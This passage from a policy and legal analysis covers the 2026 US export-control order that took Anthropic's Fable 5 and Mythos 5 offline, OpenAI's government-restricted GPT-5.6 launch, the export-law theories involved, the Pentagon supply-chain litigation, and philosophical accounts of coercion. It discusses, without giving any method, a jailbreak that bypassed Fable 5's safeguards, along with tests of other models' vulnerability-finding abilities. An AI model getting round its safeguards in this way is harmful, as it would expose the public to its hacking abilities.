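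| Warning given | Officials spent hours asking the company to cooperate | Nobody had said before Friday that Fable 5 was a national security threat |
| Speed of response | Amodei was hard to reach, and technical experts did not arrive in Washington until Sunday night | Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes, and technical staff met officials online all weekend |
| Testing before release | Anthropic had not complied with the voluntary testing regime | The government had tested Fable 5's safeguards |

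The official who made the accusation about testing told the Washington Post that Trump's executive order had established the testing regime. But that review process did not yet exist in June, so Anthropic had no procedure to follow. The official may have meant that Anthropic had offered less testing than the government wanted, but that would not mean it had failed to comply with a requirement.

Most of the available evidence on the severity of the flaw favours Anthropic. The company later gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the results.

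Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid for it. She told The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that Fable 5 was "working as intended" for defensive work. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Their letter is good evidence that many in the profession thought the response was disproportionate, but weaker evidence about the flaw itself, because it is unclear how many of them had read Amazon's report.

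The evidence most awkward for the administration involves its own testers. Anthropic says that CAISI, the testing centre inside the Commerce Department, examined both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account, but the company published it on the day the department lifted the controls, when misquoting the department would have been reckless.

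Officials also had some evidence. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof", though the public cannot examine that assessment. It is also fair to judge the officials by what they knew on the day. The warning came from Amazon, which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and the model behind Fable 5 was, by Anthropic's own description, an exceptional hacking tool. If someone had widened the bypass over the weekend, many people might have been able to use that tool. Those facts could justify a short suspension while the NSA and Anthropic compared results, but they are a weaker justification for one that lasted 18 days.

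Both sides agree that Amodei declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked. The claim that he also refused to fix it is less convincing. The fix required a new classifier, which Anthropic trained over the following weeks while working with the government. Nobody could have done that in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix or remove the model within that time was in practice a demand to remove it. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials also wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build.

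The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. An official told the Washington Post that the controls would end once Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5 and accounted for everyone who had received Mythos. The second condition had nothing to do with Amazon's report. The official also said the administration did not intend to act against other companies' products, although Anthropic said some of them could do the same things. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. This does not prove that officials were retaliating, because who had received Mythos was a genuine security concern. But a rival with an equally serious jailbreak and better relations with the White House might well have kept its model online.

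In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic said that government officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair process set by statute and based on technical facts. It objected that the letter met none of those standards.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Later that week, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

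The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies qualified. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The department had treated foreign staff as a reason to require a licence two weeks earlier, and it now exempted those who worked for named employers.

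Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. The department evidently based its decision on who would use a model as well as what the model would do for them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick also kept the right to change the scope of the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

The government lifted the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made the product slightly less useful. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted by Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's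 Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models.

### Promises that became conditions

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed what Anthropic had agreed to do. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company would proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department backed these commitments by reserving the right to reconsider whether a licence was necessary "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

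Anthropic described its plans in more detail on the same day. For new models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing. It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports with them before publication. It also promised to provide computing power for government research and to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

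Anthropic had been giving models to government testers since 2024, and it describes the commitments in its post as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. In places they go beyond the June executive order. Anthropic's promise covers any field relevant to national security, not only cyber abilities, and mentions no 30-day limit.

The larger change was that the government could now act if Anthropic went back on a promise. No official could stop Anthropic when it dropped its pause pledge in February. But if it now stopped cooperating on protocols for future models, the Commerce Department could cite the letter and require a licence again, so its promise to cooperate had become a condition for selling its existing models.

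The conditions are also vague. According to Reuters' account of the letter, Anthropic agreed to "work diligently" on the protocols. The department would decide whether it had been diligent enough. Spencer Fane's lawyers noted that the specific terms remain undisclosed and that the letter includes no criteria for bringing back the licence requirement and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. It is unclear whether the extra commitments in Anthropic's post count as "its commitments" under the letter, though a cautious company would assume that they do.

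The letter gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep its promises, but keeping them all may not be enough, because the department can also act if "circumstances change". Anthropic did get its product back on sale. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* called the conditions "the price of getting back online".

### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

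While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve customers one by one or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

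The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The Information reported that Altman told employees about the plan on 24 June and said it was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. In a memo quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview.

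OpenAI started the preview on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the limited launch a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

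CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI's staff met officials. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### How different were the two cases?

The two companies were in very different legal positions. Anthropic faced a written order and possible prosecution, while OpenAI had no known legal duty to limit its launch. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any published rule. According to Fortune (2026), it described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The commercial effects also differed, because OpenAI postponed most of its sales for about two weeks, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers had already built into their work.

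In practice the two cases looked more alike. CAISI tested both companies' models, each company's model went first to a group of users the government had vetted, and each company waited for officials to agree before general release. On 26 June more than 100 organisations could use Mythos 5, whose developer was under an order, while about 20 could use GPT-5.6, whose developer had received a request. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Mythos 5 was always meant for a restricted group and Fable 5 was still offline. Still, OpenAI's cooperation did not obviously earn it a lighter restriction at launch.

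The government was also treating GPT-5.6 much like a covered frontier model under the executive order. But the agencies had not finished designing the review for such models, and the order does not require a company to wait for approval before general release. OpenAI waited anyway, which makes its launch an early example of de facto licensing.

OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing the request might hurt it. When the request came, the models of its closest rival, Anthropic, had been offline for nearly two weeks, and Anthropic's trouble had also begun with a request that it declined. Techopedia says that Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval, but that report is thinly sourced, and the accounts of the request from Axios and OpenAI don't mention a threat. Even without a threat, a company that has seen this happen to a rival may not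 consent freely, whether or not it has a legal duty to comply.

OpenAI may also have agreed for reasons of its own. The preview gave it more time to find weaknesses, and it was planning to go public, so a quarrel with the government would have been badly timed. Altman said only that the process was not quite what the company thought "optimal". The available evidence does not show how much each motive mattered.

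On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking it to explain both cases (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked how a company can rebut a finding or appeal, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked what legal authority officials have to tell a developer to change a model and to raise the prospect of export controls if it refuses. The senators accepted that the government might have been responding to real security concerns, but warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if they could not predict when an American one might become unavailable.

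Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the June controls did not keep the product line off the market. The latest, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is available to individuals, companies and developers, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It is harder to know whether officials have threatened another withdrawal, because an "is informed" letter goes to a single company and a warning by phone may leave no public record. People learned of the June order within hours largely because Anthropic announced it. If a developer gave in to a private warning before launch, it would not have to explain why a product had disappeared.

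## Which legal powers can take a model off the market, and how secure are they?

A company takes a private warning more seriously if it believes the government could lawfully act on it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on export control law, which it had previously applied to AI mostly by restricting sales of advanced chips. Lawyers disagree about whether that law covers people who send questions to a model on its developer's servers, and no court has settled the point. The government's other ways to hurt an AI company mainly affect the company's dealings with the government and its contractors.

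### How export control law reaches a single company

The Export Control Reform Act became law in August 2018. According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), it is the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. An exporter normally checks a public control list to see whether its product needs a licence for a particular destination.

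That list had no separate entry for frontier models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added the weights of advanced models, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule stifled American innovation.

BIS can act without changing the list by sending an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They often come before a public rule. Anthropic's letter was far broader because it covered every "foreign person" in the world, which includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as companies incorporated abroad.

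The letter cited two legal grounds. One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that they need a licence, so Congress clearly expected BIS to use letters in this way.

However, the power applies only to technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving the Defense, Energy and State departments. The process must include a public comment period, and officials must consider how controls would affect the technology's development in the United States. The published legal commentary on the letter mentions no such process for frontier models, and if none took place, this legal ground is weak.

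Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, made it look weaker still at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He testified that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, he explained, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off to send an "is informed" letter. He may well be right about the letters. But section 4817 requires the departments to take part earlier, when the government decides which technologies to control, and Kessler's answer did not address that stage.

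Kessler also denied that BIS had acted because of a phone call. He said it had acted on an evaluation of the risks, and that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. His explanation is awkward for the department if Anthropic is right that CAISI considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The other ground was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these controls in 2021 through a rule called *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. The section lets BIS tell a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service will get them. It names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers countries in two other groups.

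This ground does not depend on the interagency process. Mayer Brown also thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for its concern. The letter's reach is the harder problem, because the letter turned a rule about the intelligence services of certain countries into a ban on customers in Canada and Britain. Officials could reply that only a worldwide rule would work, since a Russian agent can open an account from anywhere under a false name. But agents can buy almost anything through a middleman, so the same reasoning would let BIS require a licence for any product to any country.

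Both grounds apply only to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. The Commerce Department therefore had to assume that a company exports something when a foreign customer uses its model.

### Does using a hosted model count as an export?

The answer depends on whether the developer is said to have exported the model's weights, its outputs, or access to it as a service.

Model weights fit export control law best. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes them as the actual technology. If a developer sent its weights to a company abroad, few lawyers would doubt that this was an export. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, which stay on servers the company controls or rents, so a control on weights would give the government no reason to cut off a customer in Toronto. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, since giving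 them the weights could be a deemed export.

A model's answers do reach the customer, so they are a more promising basis for a ban. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some hacking tools are controlled items, so Rozenshtein suggests that a model's instructions for building one might count as technology. If the model gave those instructions to a foreigner, its developer might have exported them.

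Applying this theory to the June letter raises two difficulties. First, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter never mentioned answers or identified any controlled item that the models could help someone make. The letter required a licence for the models themselves. Second, the theory covers only dangerous answers, and most people use Fable 5 for ordinary work. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. Most of the public evidence on that question favours Anthropic.

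The government's remaining argument, on which the letter seems to depend, is that access itself is an export. Under the regulations, an export to a foreign user in the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access does not count because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, the source code or the model's design.

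BIS had also taken this view of cloud computing for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of software as an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. An agency can change its position, but a company could fairly complain if it learned of the change from a letter that took effect immediately.

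The government would most likely reply that access to a model should count as releasing the technology, because a determined user can extract it. In distillation, a rival laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can reproduce some of the original's abilities. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

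The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. An engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, though this is slow and difficult. Under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export. The essay concludes that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release, just as the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code one.

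The comparison is persuasive for foreign users inside the United States but less so for those abroad, because the object code exception concerns only deemed exports. For users abroad, the better argument is that the model never leaves the developer's servers. The distillation theory also gives the government a better case for limits on bulk use than for a ban on every foreign user, because a laboratory has to send an enormous number of questions to copy a model's abilities.

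Critics of the order can also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The bill would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of technology that already falls under the export regulations. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a judgment that BIS needs more authority to do this. That inference is reasonable, but a court might give it little weight, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power that an agency already has, and one chamber cannot change the law alone. If the bill became law, it would remove much of the objection to treating access as an export, but officials would still have to show that a model is a controlled item.

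Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for software that is already widely available, since it had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people. The Harvard essay calls this a plausible way out. But the exception is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better argument, which is that customers receive nothing when they use a model, so Anthropic has not distributed any software to them. A lawyer would probably use the exception only if the court decided that access was an export.

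The Berman Amendment prevents the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. The Commerce Secretary may not use section 4817 to control any technology described in the part of the law that contains the amendment, so the Harvard essay is not quite right, for controls under that section, that the export regulations lack this limit. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, the section 4817 ground could fail, although the military intelligence ground might survive.

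Rozenshtein considered the export order at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic. He had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in that dispute, so he was not inclined to favor the government. But his article appeared on 15 June, before the letter became public. Under the letter's published text, the government has to rely on the access theory, which is the hardest to reconcile with BIS's past guidance.

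BIS could strengthen its legal position by writing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category that BIS keeps for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know which kinds of model need a licence. The Treasury could try sanctions law, under which it already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But the Berman Amendment would apply directly, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. A rule or a new sanctions programme would also take longer to prepare than a letter, and officials wanted Fable 5 offline the same day.

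### What a court could review

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. That law generally requires agencies to ask for public comment before making rules, and lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained. Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from both the public comment requirement and the provisions on judicial review, apart from certain penalty proceedings (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

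The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 also contained such an exemption, and that no other major export control statute of the time did. The exemption made more sense when a typical dispute concerned a shipment of machine tools. In the June case, it meant that Anthropic could not have won simply by showing that the jailbreak was minor, that other models could do the same things, or that the letter gave inadequate reasons.

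A company can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The dispute over access suits that argument because it concerns what the word "export" covers, rather than how dangerous a model is. But when ordinary judicial review is unavailable, courts tend to require a clear breach of the statute, so a judge might let the order stand even after finding the government's reading strained.

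A company can also still bring constitutional claims, because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred such claims. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before depriving it of liberty or property. Anthropic got a few phone calls and a deadline of 90 minutes at most. The government would answer that it could not wait for a hearing because a dangerous model was already in public use. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic could have argued that officials were punishing it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon. It would have needed evidence of their motives, and the Commerce Department had cited a security reason in its letter.

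### The lawsuit that ended before a ruling

The challenge came instead from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It is an American company based in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, but some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order while the case continued.

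Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also made the argument about informational materials. Legion called the harm to its business "existential" because competitors would move ahead while it lacked the model, and it could not catch up later. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could later do the same to other developers, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

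The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims. No judge had ruled on any of them. I found no sign that the lawsuit caused the department to lift the controls, since Anthropic had already been negotiating for more than a week when Legion sued. But the outcome suited the department, which kept both its interpretation of the law and the right to require a licence from Anthropic again. Legion could probably file a new case, but it would have little to challenge without an order in force.

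### Two courts on the supply chain designation

Two courts ruled on the Pentagon's action against Anthropic earlier in 2026 and reached different conclusions. The action followed the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February, the day Trump told federal agencies to drop Anthropic's products, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military.

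The Pentagon made the designation under two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases, both on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it was challenging the designation under section 4713 of Title 41 in the federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the designation under section 3252 of Title 10, along with the wider bans, in a federal trial court in California.

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's directive and the designation before her. The government appealed. On 27 August, Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic in her final decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a hearing before acting. She also found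 that the designation was arbitrary and did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

Lin was struck by how little evidence the government produced. It gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions the memorandum was meant to justify. By the time of her ruling, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had become more hostile in the press.

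The appeals court in Washington disagreed on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, because Anthropic could train the model to follow its contractual restrictions, and a defence system that relied on Claude might then fail when soldiers needed it. He rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on AI policy.

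The judges differed partly about a technical fact. Lin accepted that once Claude was running on government systems, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used it or enforce its restrictions. Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic might train the model to refuse before delivering it. Both points can be true, but Katsas's seems more relevant to whether an army can rely on a model. However, the same concern applies to every supplier that trains its models to refuse some requests, so it does not explain why only Anthropic was a security risk.

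The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had written the statute to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that the majority's reading would force a contractor to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. By contrast, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential military supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

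Both decisions currently stand, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to Anthropic's request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

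The designation can cost a company a great deal of money without taking its model off the market. Raw Story's *Trump's bid to blacklist Anthropic as national security threat* reports that Anthropic attributed the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in cancelled and stalled contracts partly to the government's actions. But Anthropic could still sell to everyone else. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that the government's lawyers told the California court that defence contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. This restriction was much narrower than Hegseth's original ban.

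The California ruling would only partly help a company challenge an export order. Lin's finding that the designation was arbitrary rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which a company cannot use against most export controls. Her findings on free speech and fair procedure rested on the Constitution, so a company could make similar arguments about an "is informed" letter. She rejected only one claim outright, that the government had violated the separation of powers by exceeding its powers. That should worry a company whose best remaining argument is that officials went beyond the statute.

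Officials remain interested in supply chain powers. By December 2026 the government had also restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes such powers as an increasingly important security tool.

### Government contracts and the Defense Production Act

The government's most secure power is its right to choose its suppliers. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whichever company it liked, but ruled against everything else it had done. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so a company that wants one has to accept that term.

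A company can also turn the contract down and keep its other customers. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, too little to make a leading developer give up a principle it considers essential. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government's buying power matters more to a smaller developer, or to one whose private customers also work for the government and want one model for all their work.

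Unlike powers that take a product off the market, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to supply what it needs for national defence. When Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, he warned that he might use it to make the company provide Claude without its restrictions. He chose the supply chain designation instead. Lin treated the threat as evidence against him, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

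The Act is therefore poorly suited to withdrawing a model from the public. At most, an order giving the government priority might leave other customers with less computing power. It is also unclear whether officials could use the Act to make a company retrain a model or drop terms of use, rather than deliver a product it already sells. The threat of such an order could still influence negotiations, because a company that refused would have to go to court to find out whether the order was lawful.

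### Why a company may give in before a court rules

Anthropic sued the Pentagon ten days after Hegseth's announcement. It does not appear to have sued the Commerce Department, although the export order cut off every customer's access to its two newest models. When reporters asked about Legion's lawsuit, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

The timing helps explain the difference. Judge Lin issued her preliminary injunction in 17 days, which is quick for a federal court. If Anthropic had sued over the export order on the day it arrived and won at the same speed, it would have got its models back on 29 June, one day before the department lifted the controls. A slower ruling would not have helped. The appeals court in Washington took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's emergency request in the supply chain case, and more than six months to decide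 the case. When they refused the request, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during an active conflict, and a court might weigh an export order on a powerful hacking tool in the same way.

A company also could not safely ignore the order while it waited for a ruling. Breaking an export order is an offence even if the company has good arguments that the order is invalid, and its executives could go to prison if those arguments failed. Section 4819 also makes it unlawful to help someone else break such an order, so the cloud companies that host a model might cut off access to it.

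Negotiation offered Anthropic a faster way back to the market, but it required the department's cooperation, which a lawsuit might have made harder to get. The company may have had other reasons not to sue. It had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and it may have expected the dispute to end quickly. Even so, the department got new promises from Anthropic without having to defend its reading of the law in court.

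Legal doubt somewhat limits the government's leverage. If the developer will not sue, a customer can, as Legion did, and a company with other products to sell can better afford a long case. Officials also risk losing the power altogether if a court rules against them, so they have reason to use it sparingly and to settle quickly when they do.

They still mention it, however. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under the voluntary framework. Kessler answered that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal", which BIS could use to restrict the models of any company that bypassed the process in the June executive order. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Kessler, whose agency issues export licences, was telling companies what might happen if they stayed out.

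## When does a threat make an agreement involuntary?

After Jeffrey Kessler's remark about the "tools at our disposal", a developer could still stay out of the government's review without breaking any law, so joining remained voluntary in one sense. But people also call an agreement involuntary if the person had no real alternative, or if someone pressured them without any right to do so. These tests can give different results. A patient who will die without an amputation has no real alternative, but a surgeon who offers it for a fair fee does her no wrong. A shopkeeper has no legal duty to hire a man who threatens to break his windows, but few people would say he hired the man freely. The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer used both examples in *Symposium on Coercion* (1997).

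### What separates a threat from an offer?

The modern debate began with a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another into not doing something if and only if:

- the first party aims to keep the second from doing it;
- the first party communicates a claim to the second;
- according to that claim, if the second party does it, the first will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable than not doing it;
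- the second party finds the claim credible;
- the second party does not do it; and
- the second party holds back partly to make that consequence less likely.

The threat has to be credible, but the threatener need not be able to carry it out. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay, points out that a successful bluff still coerces. The threatened person also has to comply. By this definition, officials did not coerce Dario Amodei when they urged him by phone on 12 June to withdraw Fable 5, because he refused. Kiener notes in *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry, that many philosophers drop this requirement when asking whether the threatener behaved wrongly, rather than whether an agreement is binding.

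Most of the disagreement since 1969 has been about what makes a proposal a threat. A robber and a salesman both attach a consequence to someone's choice. If the robber's victim refuses, she ends up worse off than if she had never met him, while a customer who refuses the salesman just goes without the product. Philosophers call the situation used for this comparison the baseline. Nozick defined it as the normal course of events, but "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen.

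Nozick illustrated the difference between the two baselines with a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens, but a threat when compared with what ought to happen, because the owner should not beat the slave at all. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, so he concluded that the owner was threatening the slave.

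Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* uses a moral baseline throughout and sets two conditions for a threat to be coercive. The threatener must propose to leave the other person worse off than that person ought to be, which usually means violating a right. The other person must also have no reasonable choice but to give in, so a trivial threat does not coerce anyone even if it is wrongful.

Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and made the commitment to close only to influence the vote. It is a warning if the employer would close the factory anyway and is only informing the workers. The handout treats as disputed a mixed case in which the employer would close anyway but says so to influence the vote. Officials who talk publicly about export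 controls may be in this position. They might restrict a dangerous model whatever its developer did, but mention the power to encourage developers to cooperate.

### The inspector and the kitchen

Suppose a food inspector finds rats in a restaurant's kitchen and gives the owner a week to get rid of them or close, although the inspector could lawfully close the kitchen at once. By Wertheimer's test this is not coercion, even though the owner has no reasonable alternative, because she has no right to serve food from that kitchen. Nozick's account gives the same result if inspectors normally close kitchens with rats. But if the town's inspectors had always ignored rats, closing would leave the owner worse off than she had reason to expect. On Nozick's account the inspector would then be threatening her, because she would prefer the old practice as the baseline.

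The June order had no precedent, so Anthropic clearly lost out compared with what usually happened. But if officials withdrew models often enough, withdrawal would become normal, and by this measure a threat to withdraw one would no longer count as a threat. A moral baseline avoids this problem but raises the harder question of whether a developer has a right to keep selling a model that officials consider dangerous.

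Now suppose the kitchen is clean, and the inspector threatens to close it unless the owner joins a voluntary training scheme. Both philosophers would call this a threat, and it would meet Wertheimer's test for coercion if the closure would ruin her before she could get the decision reversed. Or suppose there are rats, but the inspector will overlook them if the owner stops criticising the mayor. He is entitled to close the kitchen, so closing it would leave her no worse off than she ought to be. Kiener explains that some philosophers still call such a proposal coercive, as they do blackmail, because it improperly ties a legitimate act to an unrelated demand.

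Other philosophers define coercion without appealing to morality. On their view, a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot coerces him, and is right to do so. The inspector who finds rats also coerces the owner, with good reason. This is closer to how most people talk about the state. But Wertheimer replies, persuasively, that these philosophers still need a moral argument to decide whether the pressure makes an agreement invalid, so their definition only postpones the moral question.

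### What courts look for

Courts apply different tests for coercion in different areas of law, and most of these tests fit AI developers only loosely. This lends some support to the law professor R. George Wright, who argues in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law* that the law has no reasonably determinate idea of coercion and that looking for one is a distraction.

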